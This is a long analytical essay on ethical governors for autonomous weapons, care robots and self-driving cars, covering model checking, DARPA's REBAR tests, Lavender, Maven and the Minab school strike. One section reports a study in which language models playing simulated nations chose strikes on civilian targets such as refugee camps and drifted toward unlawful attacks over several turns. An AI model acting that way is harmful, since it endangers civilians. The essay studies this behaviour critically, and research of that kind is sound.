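Better formulas could fix these faults, but a weight that separates options well would still not be a morally right weight. Akay and colleagues give the example of casualties that remain high in every military scenario, and say casualties should count for less because their variance is low. This is harmless if every option kills the same number of people, since no weight on casualties could then change the ranking. When the options differ slightly, it does harm, because a difference of three deaths matters just as much when the average is 200 as when it is 5.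 Lowering the weight also hides the possibility that every option is unacceptable and the commander should choose none.

Akay and colleagues accept that information and moral importance are different. They answer that the decision-maker approves the measures beforehand, and that the range of each scale should already reflect how much the measure matters. But if a commander has chosen the scales so that a point of proportionality is worth a point of force protection, equal weights are correct, and any weights the software calculates will override the commander's judgement. The commander chooses among the final options but may never see those the weights ruled out. Akay and colleagues also suggest that an autonomous system could use the method to decide whether to fire, in which case nobody would make a final choice.

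### What a proof can establish

Once people have agreed on the rules, engineers can sometimes prove that the code follows them. In *model checking*, a program checks whether a stated property holds in every state the software can reach. Testing, by contrast, can only show that the software behaved correctly in the cases someone tried.

Dennis and colleagues did this for their version of Winfield's consequence engine, the governor that simulates each action before choosing one. They gave it four abstract actions. Each action could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human has a collision, or the robot has one. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four, and the model checker covered every one. One property they proved was, in words:

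If the engine selects action 1 and predicts that the human will end up in the hole, then it predicts the same outcome for actions 2, 3 and 4.

The engine therefore never picks an action that is predicted to end in a fall if another action is predicted to avoid one. The property covers only predicted outcomes, so if the simulator wrongly predicts that a path is safe, the engine can send someone into the hole without violating it.

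Dennis and colleagues also put the engine in a small simulated world, a five-by-five grid containing a robot, two people and a hole in the centre. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody fell in, because although the first person never did, the second fell in with a probability of about 72%.

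The engine had followed its rules. The robot could not tell that anyone was in danger until they had moved, so it first went to the safe square nearest its goal, in the far corner. This put the hole between the robot and the second person, and by the time it detected the danger, it had no safe path to them. Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot saved anyone it believed to be in danger whenever it also believed it had a safe path. But the rule did not require the robot to stay where it could help, because the engine looked only one action ahead.

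Dennis and Fisher distinguish between coding a stated rule incorrectly and stating a rule that doesn't reflect people's values. A proof by model checking can rule out the first kind of error but not the second. In the speed-limit experiment, a program that issued no tickets and one that issued hundreds could both have passed a check against what their programmers intended.

Software can help find the second kind of error, though it cannot determine which version of a rule is right. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models translate ten provisions of EU law into logical conditions. For each pair of translations, a solver searched for combinations of facts that led to different verdicts, and another model turned some of these into short scenarios for a lawyer to consider. Translations with very similar structures still led to different verdicts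 in many cases, so reading them side by side would not have been enough to find the differences.

One disagreement concerned Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI. The models split evenly over whether it prohibits using biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement, and legal commentators are also divided. The method could be useful for governors because it finds disputed cases before a machine has to act on them and doesn't need a correct answer for comparison. But it misses any mistake that every translation shares. It also relies on a language model to match concepts across translations, and Vernie and Grabmair could not measure how accurately the model did this.

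### When rules conflict

Two reasonable rules can conflict. In Arkin's governor, any prohibition outweighs every obligation. This ordering works for a weapon that can hold fire, but it gives no guidance when every option, including doing nothing, breaks a prohibition.

ETHAN, a system that Dennis and Fisher describe, handles such cases by ranking principles. It was designed for unmanned aircraft in emergencies. A planner proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people", "do not collide with aircraft" or the rules of the air. ETHAN then orders the plans with a policy for the current context. If one plan breaks only the rules of the air and the others risk hitting people, a sensible policy would rank that plan first. Model checking confirmed that ETHAN chooses a plan that violates a principle only when the policy ranks every alternative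 as worse.

A strict ranking has the drawback that the smallest violation of a higher principle outweighs the largest violation of a lower one. The consequence engine that Dennis and colleagues verified considers harm to humans first and harm to the robot only to break ties. It would therefore drive the robot into a hole to avoid gently bumping into someone. They proved that the engine follows this order but acknowledge that the order is too simple, since a robot facing destruction might reasonably come too close to a person to save itself.

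Adding up harms has the opposite drawback, because many small harms can outweigh a large one. Within the category of humans, the same engine adds the scores for everyone affected. With Winfield's original scores of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, bumping into three people would count as 12, so the engine would let one person fall instead. The proof would not have revealed this, because each action in the check could cause at most one human collision and one human fall. Designers can avoid this result by ranking falls above collisions, but then no number of collisions could outweigh one fall.

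The right order can also depend on the situation. Dennis and colleagues mention home robots, which may have to choose between protecting a person's privacy and reporting a problem. If reporting always comes first, the robot will tell a nurse about every private matter that might affect someone's health, and if privacy always comes first, it will keep quiet about an overdose. ETHAN improves on a single order by using separate policies for different contexts. But somebody has to decide which contexts to distinguish and write an order for each, and any context they leave out is another gap in coverage.

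## What military tests and use have shown

No army is publicly known to have fielded a weapon with a governor of Arkin's kind. Armies keep most of their targeting software secret, so one could exist, but nobody has published a count of what such a governor blocked or let through in combat. The evidence comes from simulations, in which testers know the right answer, and from real targeting systems that have some of a governor's parts. Those systems estimate who or what a target is, and commanders limit how much harm a strike may do, but people still approve the attacks.

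### The ASIMOV programme

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, runs a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, or ASIMOV. It aims to quantify how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act in it. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." DARPA has contracted Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, CoVar, Kitware, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales to develop simulated scenarios and ways of scoring behaviour (DARPA, 2024). The programme builds no weapons, autonomous systems or algorithms for such systems.

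DARPA's *ASIMOV* measures systems against "military operational values", which it defines as the principles that guide military personnel during operations. Following the commander's intent is central to these values. A system could therefore score well by faithfully serving a commander with bad intentions, which is close to what Matthias fears. DARPA does meet one of his demands, since it is working in public and intends to let anyone use the resulting tools.

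### REBAR

One product of the programme is a test for autonomous systems, published in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026). It starts from the principles that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The team broke these down into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 *observables*, which software can check in the log of a simulation. One observable is whether a drone detects a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it.

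Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on the conditions. For detecting vehicles, these are darkness, rain, fog and altitude. REBAR rates each condition separately and uses the lowest rating, on the principle that a success should earn credit only for the easiest condition. This guards against overstating successes but can make failures look worse than they are. A flight through darkness and thick fog would have a difficulty of only 10 if there were no rain.

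REBAR then produces a score, based on the difficulty of what the drone did successfully, and a "confidence", the share of observables it achieved. The two have to be read together, because a drone that fails an easy observable can score higher than one that achieves them all. In the paper's worked example, an attribute depends on three observables with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. A drone that achieves all three scores 30, the lowest of them, with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest one, that observable is excluded, and the score rises to 50 while confidence falls to 67%.

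Testers can replace the drone's real vision software and feed the drone either perfect information about the scene or information degraded by a known amount. This is the most useful feature for studying governors. If a violation disappears when the information is perfect, perception caused it; otherwise, the fault is in the reasoning or the rules.

Diller and colleagues tested REBAR on a simulated quadcopter that searched for targets such as a mobile radar. Across 215 configurations, they varied the drone's direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, and how many civilians were present and how close they were. The drone classified enemies, bystanders and other objects well, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets that had bystanders nearby, even in configurations rated low in difficulty. The team concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians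 are likely to be.

The drone's conditions for engaging a target suggest why. It needed enough confidence in the detection, several views from different angles, and the same label over consecutive frames. All of these concern whether the target is what it appears to be. The vision software could also pick out bystanders, but no rule used that information. In terms of the earlier error arithmetic, coverage of such violations was zero, so even perfect detection would have prevented none of them. The obvious repair is a prohibition like Arkin's rule on cultural landmarks, but for bystanders.

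Even if the drone had had such a rule, poor distance estimates might have caused some violations, because a system can recognise a bystander and still misjudge how far away they are. A run with perfect information could test this, but Diller and colleagues report no results from swapping the vision software.

Anyone could have found this gap without the 215 simulations by reading the list of conditions. Such testing is more useful for a system with learned norms, which has no list to read. Even then, it can find only the gaps that somebody thought to write an observable for.

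### Language models in a simulated war

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested what language models do when they choose the targets. Each simulation had six invented countries in an air conflict, all played by the same model. In each of 14 turns, each country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The list included five military targets, five civilian targets, and five "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as power stations. Drinkall gave every dual-use and civilian target an expected death toll, averaged from three real attacks, such as 5 for a bridge, 86 for a refugee camp and 221 for a residential area.

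He ran 30 simulations with each of three models. The last two columns show the average expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike, in the first four turns and the last five:

| Model | Runs with a civilian target | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Deaths per strike, early | Deaths per strike, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
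| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

LLaMA-3.1 was clearly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 to attack a civilian target in a given run, while the difference between those two could be chance. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 each struck civilian targets in only a minority of runs. Gemini 2.5 made about 27 such strikes, all in 5 of its 30 runs, and LLaMA-3.1 made about 104 in 20 runs. Both averaged about five per affected run, and GPT-4o's average was similar. The models therefore differed mainly in how often they attacked civilians at all, and much less in how many strikes they made in those runs. Perhaps one country's attack on civilians prompted others to respond in kind.

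The prompt named each target, so these violations, such as choosing to bomb a refugee camp, were not errors of perception. A governor with five prohibitions, one for each civilian target, would have blocked all of them without estimating anything. The dual-use strikes, about 15 to 17 per run, would have been much harder for it to handle because their legality depends on proportionality.

Drinkall cautions that half of the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and that no human players faced the same scenario. All three models are also several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current ones would do. The method may stay useful for longer than the figures. Other researchers have measured whether models refuse openly unlawful orders, but Drinkall argues that this can miss a model that drifts towards unlawful attacks over several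 turns.

### Lavender

In real wars, armies have mostly used statistical software to recommend targets. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, *‘Lavender’*, relies on anonymous intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential targets. They also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army relied on it almost completely and it marked as many as 37,000 people.

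According to the investigation quoted by Longreads (2024), the army knew that Lavender had an error rate of about 10%. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was a man. Nordot reports that the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a low-level member of Hamas, and as many as 100 to kill a commander.

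The army disputes much of this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army says that the data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists.

Both accounts can be true in a narrow sense, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name has still made a decision. At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check described would catch a woman Lavender had marked by mistake, but it would miss any civilian man marked the same way.

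The number of civilian deaths permitted per strike probably mattered more than the error rate in identifying targets. Suppose an army carries out ten strikes on low-level targets, each strike kills 15 bystanders, and one of the ten targets is not a militant. The strikes kill 151 civilians in total. Perfect identification would have prevented the mistaken strike and its 16 deaths, while a limit of 5 bystanders per strike would have prevented at least 100 deaths. A governor that strictly enforced a limit of 15 would have permitted all ten strikes. The example exaggerates the difference because real strikes often kill fewer people than the limit allows.

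Such a limit works like the "price tags" that Zając proposes for classes of target. If the officers' account is right, the army set these limits very loosely in Gaza, at least for junior targets. The limit also made each identification error worse, because when Lavender wrongly classed a man as a militant, he became a target and the army was permitted to kill 15 of his neighbours along with him.

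### Maven and the school in Minab

The main American system is Maven, which Palantir makes. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can suggest which unit should strike a target and with which weapon. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

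*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in discussing the war in Iran. Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved since, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish targets it missed from civilians it mistook for targets.

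A system can also identify an object correctly without establishing whether it is a lawful target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A third, who lost his right arm, says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Even if he is right, Maven made no mistake in detecting the vehicle, but the rule of distinction depends on who was inside.

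Shabibi also studied US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against claims that Maven made strikes more precise, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes that used it is still secret and other things may have changed at the same time.

The worst documented case is the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its own review, but *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises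 Bloomberg's account of it. In that account, the investigators named old intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts as well as too much reliance on AI.

The mistake seems to have been years old. According to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the military identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. An analyst had noted in 2019 that it was a school, but The Decoder reports that the note was stored in a tool with no link to the target database. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer would have had to compare them with older images to notice the changes.

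Accounts of the software's role conflict. Semafor's sources blamed people, while Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. Either way, the error was factual. The laws of war already protect schools, and a governor with an absolute ban on attacking them would have checked the same record, found the site listed as a factory and permitted the strike. A certainty threshold would not have helped much either, unless someone had programmed the system to treat older records as less certain. A rule about evidence, such as one blocking strikes based on images more than a few months old, might have saved the school.

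*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed 10 civilians in 2021. Armies clearly don't need AI to make such mistakes, but Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures. The pace of the war makes this plausible. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, more than 450 a day, and a wrong database entry is more dangerous when software helps turn thousands of entries into strikes within days.

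There were also fewer people to catch the mistake. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. According to ProPublica, officials had shelved a plan to reduce civilian deaths the year before. They had also loosened the limits on strikes by letting lower-ranking commanders authorise them and widening the categories of permitted targets. The estimate at Minab was wrong, but looser limits and fewer checks made it easier for that estimate to lead to a missile strike.

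Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. Such a check is fairly close to a governor, and it might work because the map doesn't come from the same database as the target.

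*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues that nothing obliges the Pentagon to pause after a strike that gravely harms civilians. Arkin's ethical adaptor, which disarms a robot after unexpectedly harmful strikes, is such a rule. With 157 unexpected deaths, its formula gives at least 0.5 × (157 + 50) = 103.5 even at the highest military necessity, which exceeds the maximum of 100 and would disable every weapon. But the adaptor governs a single robot, while an error in a shared database would call for a pause in every strike that relies on it, which is much harder to ask of an army on the first day of a war.

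### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the designs discussed so far, the weapon's owner decides which constraints to install. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, are in dispute over whether a supplier may add its own. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that Claude was widely reported to have powered Maven in several American strikes, though not necessarily the one on Minab.

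Anthropic set its limits by contract rather than in code. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, the company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused the day before the deadline. On 3 March, Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. The department then ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

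Both sides accepted limits. Anthropic wanted two that the department could not lift, while the department wanted the law to be the only limit. The department's own officials would usually be the first to interpret that law, and "any lawful use" would probably include autonomous weapons, since the Geneva talks have produced no binding rules on them.

There is a good argument for the department's position. Voters did not choose Anthropic, and an army has reason to worry about depending on a tool whose maker can decide how it may be used. But Matthias's main objection to ethical governors is that armies write their own rules, and a supplier is one of the few outsiders able to insist on a different one. The supplier may also know better than its customer how often its model makes mistakes.

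Even if Anthropic had won, its ban on autonomous warfare presumably wouldn't have covered strikes in which software recommends a target and a person approves it, which is how the armies in Gaza and Iran say they work.

On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to use Claude was a national security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably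 take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. Unless the full court takes the case, the department can keep excluding a supplier that insists on its own limits.

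## Whether the design transfers to care robots and road vehicles

Arkin has long held that his governor could work outside war. In 2012, Arkin and colleagues called its components suitable for "domestic and healthcare settings". Asked about service robots in *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (Weng, 2017), Arkin said that generality was the whole point of the architecture and that his laboratory had already built a version for care. He hoped similar robots might one day help parents in conflict with their teenagers, or couples in marriage counselling. *Ethics and Security Automata* (Welsh, 2018) extends the governor to traffic, bars, rescues, sacrifices and contracts. Welsh's version draws on five ethical theories, whereas Arkin relied mainly on the duties in the laws of war.

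One objection to transferring the design is that war has better written rules than most of ordinary life. For example, there is no agreed list of things a home helper must never say to a patient.

Arkin makes a much narrower claim for the military governor than for the architecture. He told Weng that the governor suits only narrow missions, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, because nobody can yet put all the laws of war into code, let alone all of morality. The two claims are compatible, since an architecture can be general even if every set of rules written for it is narrow. But somebody has to write new rules for each use, which will be much harder for some uses than for others.

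### What a domain has to supply

Four features of a domain seem likely to matter most. One is whether people have already written and accepted rules for it. Traffic law already governs driving. A bartending robot may be subject to a law against serving drunk customers, but it would have hardly any rules for dealing with a regular who drinks alone every night. If accepted rules don't exist, the engineers have to make them up, and coverage will depend on which situations they think of.

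The facts in the rules also have to be measurable. Software can measure a speed or a distance directly, but it has to infer that someone is drunk from signs such as slurred speech, which may have another cause.

A veto works best when there is a safe default, which is usually to do nothing. It also helps to have time to ask a person, and a system that can safely wait usually has that time.

War has written rules, and a drone can usually hold fire, both of which make an ethical governor easier to build. But proportionality has no agreed unit of measurement, and the enemy tries to make the facts hard to establish, so some civilian uses may well be easier.

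### A mediator for Parkinson's patients

Parkinson's disease can weaken the muscles of the face until a person's expression hardly changes, a symptom called *facial masking*. Pettinati and Arkin (2018) report in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* that even experienced caregivers tend to see these patients as more depressed and less mentally able than patients without masking. In a five-year project with Tufts University, Arkin's laboratory set out to build a robot that would sit in on care sessions and protect the patient's dignity.

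*Intervening Ethical Governor*, the project's web page, divides the work between two components. An adaptor looks for moments when the patient is embarrassed and the caregiver shows too little empathy, and responds with gestures. The governor handles more extreme events, and can make the robot speak. Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, gave it four prohibitions and two obligations:

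| Rule | What the software must detect | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice is well above its usual level for a set time | Suggests calming down |
| No foul language | The patient has used more than a set number of offensive words | Suggests calming down |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, other than to say "uh-huh" or similar | Suggests calming down |
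| No withdrawal | The patient's voice is below a set level for a set time | Asks if the patient feels bad, asks for an answer or tells a joke |
| Stay in the session | The patient's seat is empty for a set time | Asks the patient to come back |
| Keep everyone safe | The situation matches a listed risk to the patient or caregiver | Asks them to stop |

Microphones and a pressure sensor in the seat supply most of the evidence. The list of risks comes from the patient's medical history and doctor's instructions. The governor compares this evidence with its rules, as the military version does. If several rules apply, it follows an order of priority, with safety first. It then picks a phrase and a gesture at random from the set for that rule, and stops using any response that has not worked.

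Each rule is a record in nearly the same format as the military constraints, with one extra field for the response. The drone's governor didn't need that field because its only positive output was permission to fire.

What the governor checks changed much more. The drone's governor examines an action that a machine has proposed, while the care robot's monitors two people. Dennis and Fisher point out that it acts only when an ethical rule prompts it to intervene. It hardly fits the usual definition of a governor, because it doesn't check any machine's proposals, including the robot's own remarks. None of its six rules would stop the robot from humiliating a patient by telling them to calm down.

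### Rules borrowed from the clinic

The rules have written sources, though none was intended for this purpose. The three rules about anger come from a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse and from general advice on controlling anger and handling angry patients. The rules about withdrawal and leaving the session come from work on rapport between therapists and patients.

Guidance of this kind tells professionals how to manage patients, so five of the six rules restrict only the patient. Arkin told Weng that the governor reacts when a patient or a caregiver starts to yell, but the yelling rule that Shim and Arkin published measures only the patient's voice. The care robot's constraints mostly restrain the weaker party, whose dignity the robot is supposed to protect, whereas those in the military design restrain whoever holds the weapon.

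The facts are fairly easy to measure, but the rules may be wrong about what they mean. Parkinson's often makes the voice quieter as well as reducing facial expression. If a patient is chatting happily but too quietly to meet the threshold, the robot could class them as withdrawn and ask if they felt bad. This is close to the mistake the project set out to correct, in which caregivers misread masked faces.

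Shim and Arkin reduced this problem in detecting yelling by measuring each patient's average volume in the first few minutes and setting the threshold a fixed amount above it. They also made the governor wait before treating a seat as empty, since a patient who shifts position can briefly seem to have left. They planned to set the thresholds and delays by experiment but had not yet done so.

### What older viewers thought of the robot

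In *An intervening ethical governor for a robot mediator in patient-caregiver relationship*, Shim, Arkin and Pettinatti (2017) put the governor on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and tested how people felt about it. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020) report in *Assistive robots for the social management of health* that the team recorded four acted scenes in which the patient had an angry outburst, withdrew, tried to leave or broke a safety requirement. Nine elderly people watched the videos and answered open-ended questions. Arkin told Weng that the tests had not yet included Parkinson's patients.

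The viewers thought the robot was right to intervene for safety. They disliked the other three interventions, in which the robot sounded judgemental, commanding and critical of the patient. If the robot told them to calm down, one viewer said, "I'd smack him" (Torres, 2017, *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?*). Some also asked whether both parties would have to consent to the robot's presence.

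Nine people are too few to settle much, but an occupational therapy expert who reviewed the original rules had already told the team that the interventions should not blame patients. The team revised them, but the viewers still heard blame. Better wording might have helped, but it seems more likely that people object to a machine correcting a sick person's manners, however politely. The same advice can be acceptable from a therapist whom the patient knows and has agreed to see.

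Because actors played the scenes, the study provides little evidence of how often the robot would intervene at the wrong moment. Such false alarms matter a good deal because wrongly accusing a patient of yelling causes the kind of indignity the robot is meant to prevent, whereas the army loses an opportunity when a drone's governor blocks a lawful strike.

The viewers suggested that the robot subtly alert the caregiver and leave the rest to them. This takes advantage of the fact that, unlike in war, a responsible person is usually in the room. A false alarm would also do much less harm, since the caregiver could ignore it. The weakness is that the caregiver may be the one behaving badly.

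Pettinati and Arkin's later model watches both the caregiver and the patient. It looks for a caregiver who averts their gaze or raises their voice, a patient who is withdrawn or hostile, and moments when either fails to respond to the other's feelings. The robot addresses the most important problem it detects, but it can also do nothing. These states are much harder to recognise than an empty seat. Pettinati and Arkin planned to have people label recorded conversations, measure how well software matched the labels, and only then let a robot intervene by itself. That seems the right order, though they were still setting up the study when they published the model.

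### Robots that check their own actions

Other care robots are closer to the original design because they check their own actions. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants (2024)* simulates a robot that reminds residents to take their medication, the kind of case GenEth learned its rules from. A resident can acknowledge or snooze a reminder, and the robot detects whether they have taken the dose. If they haven't, its ethical layer chooses what the robot does next.

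The robot records every exchange, and a care worker elsewhere reviews the records several times a week. That is often enough for most vitamins but not for insulin, where leaving the matter to the next review in effect lets the resident miss the dose. Whether there is time to ask a person therefore depends on the medicine.

A care robot can also ask the person whose interests are at stake. In an example from Dennis and Fisher, a home robot whose owner smokes might check that the owner understands the dangers and, if so, leave them to smoke in peace. A rule about smoking could not settle the case by itself, because the right action depends on what the owner knows and wants, which the robot can find out most easily by asking.

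### A safe distance by formula

Road traffic has plenty of written rules and many facts that sensors can measure, but no action is always safe. A drone can hold fire and a mediator can keep quiet, whereas a car that suddenly stops on a motorway may cause a crash. The car also has no time to ask anyone, since at 72 kilometres per hour it travels 20 metres every second.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, deals with this by defining a safe distance and telling the car how to restore it. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed it in 2017. RSS has rules for several situations, of which the simplest is following another car. The minimum distance is

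d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the car in front. The formula covers a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond and, until then, is accelerating at its maximum rate, a. It then brakes at b_min or harder. The first three terms add up how far the rear car travels before it stops, and the last subtracts how far the front car travels.

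Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second. Let the response time be 1 second, the acceleration 2 m/s², the rear car's braking 4 m/s² and the front car's braking 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then

20 + 1 + 22² / 8 − 20² / 16 = 56.5 metres

A driver keeping a two-second gap would be 40 metres behind. If the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car must start braking within its response time. So RSS replaces "do nothing" with a specific action, and works rather like a shield around whatever planner drives the car.

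The formula uses a limit on how hard the front car could brake, so it doesn't need a prediction of what that car will do. This removes one large source of error. But the car still has to measure both speeds and the distance between them, and errors in the measured speeds make the calculated safe distance wrong. If its sensors measure the front car's speed as 22 metres per second instead of 20, the formula gives about 51 metres, which is 5 metres too short. If worn brakes can manage only 3 m/s², the car needs about 77 metres, but the formula still gives the distance for brakes in good condition. If the camera misses the front car altogether, the car can't apply the rule.

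Choosing the limits is also a moral decision, even though the formula looks like physics. Cutting the response time to half a second reduces the distance from 56.5 metres to about 40. Assuming instead that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s² alone reduces it to about 48. Looser assumptions let more cars use the road but make a crash more likely when someone brakes unusually hard. IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, lists the assumptions about other road users that safety models like RSS should consider, but does not set their values.

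RSS is mainly about responsibility. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes it as guaranteeing safety in the sense that the car will not be responsible for an accident. This guarantee is useful to a manufacturer, and there would be very few crashes if every vehicle kept to it. But it doesn't settle how to divide the risk that remains. The formula gives the same following distance behind a motorcyclist as behind a lorry with the same speed and brakes, though a collision would injure the motorcyclist far more severely than the lorry driver.

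### Dividing the risk

Geisslinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, focus mainly on how risk is divided between a car's passengers and other people. Passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them whatever the risk to others, so manufacturers have an incentive to build cars that shift more of the risk onto everyone else. Matthias makes a similar complaint about weapons, that the governor's owner has interests of their own.

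Their planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and works out the risk of each path u to each road user:

R(u) = max (p(u) × H(u))

The planner multiplies p, the probability of a collision at a given moment, by H, the harm it would do on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses the highest product along the path. The value of p comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain those predictions are. For H, the team used American crash data to estimate the probability of a serious injury from the speeds, masses and angle of impact. They deliberately left out age, gender and other personal characteristics.

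In the harm model, mass strongly affects how much a collision changes each party's speed. When a 1,500-kilogram car hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by less than 0.5. The model also treats people outside vehicles separately, because they have no vehicle around them for protection.

The planner then sorts the paths into four levels of validity. It considers a path that exceeds the *maximum acceptable risk* only if there is nothing better, so the car will stay behind a cyclist when overtaking is too dangerous. This step is the closest to a governor, although it still allows a bad path when there are no good ones, much like the fallback in some shields. The planner then picks a path from the best available level. It normally chooses the one with the best combined score for risk, progress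 and comfort, but if no path is fully valid, it considers only risk.

Four principles determine the cost of risk:

- **Bayes.** Keep the average risk to all road users low.
- **Equality.** Keep the differences between their risks small.
- **Maximin.** Keep the worst possible harm to anyone small, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility.** Give less weight to risks that people create for themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules.

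Each of these is reasonable, but together they can produce a bad choice. Suppose one path exposes a cyclist to a 5% risk and another driver to a 1% risk, while a second path exposes both to 5%. The worst possible harm is the same on both paths. The second path raises the average risk from 3% to 5% but cuts the difference from 4 percentage points to zero. With equal weights, the average and the difference add up to 7 for the first path and 5 for the second, so the planner chooses the second, which endangers the driver more without making the cyclist any safer. Philosophers call this the *levelling-down objection* to equality. A low enough weight on equality would avoid the problem in this case.

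The 2022 version of the responsibility principle has a more mechanical fault. Geisslinger and colleagues intend the principle to give less weight to a rule-breaker's risk without making that risk desirable. But they divide by the number of road users in their Bayes formula and not in their responsibility formula. If there are five road users and a jaywalker is half responsible, the Bayes formula adds a fifth of the jaywalker's risk to the car's cost, and the responsibility formula subtracts half of that risk. On these two terms, putting the jaywalker in more danger lowers the cost. Dividing the responsibility formula by the number of road users as well would fix this.

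### Two thousand simulated scenarios

The team compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one that ignored risk. All three drove through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. The ethical planner used equal weights. Other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the team left out the responsibility principle. The fault in that principle's formula therefore could not have shown up in the simulations.

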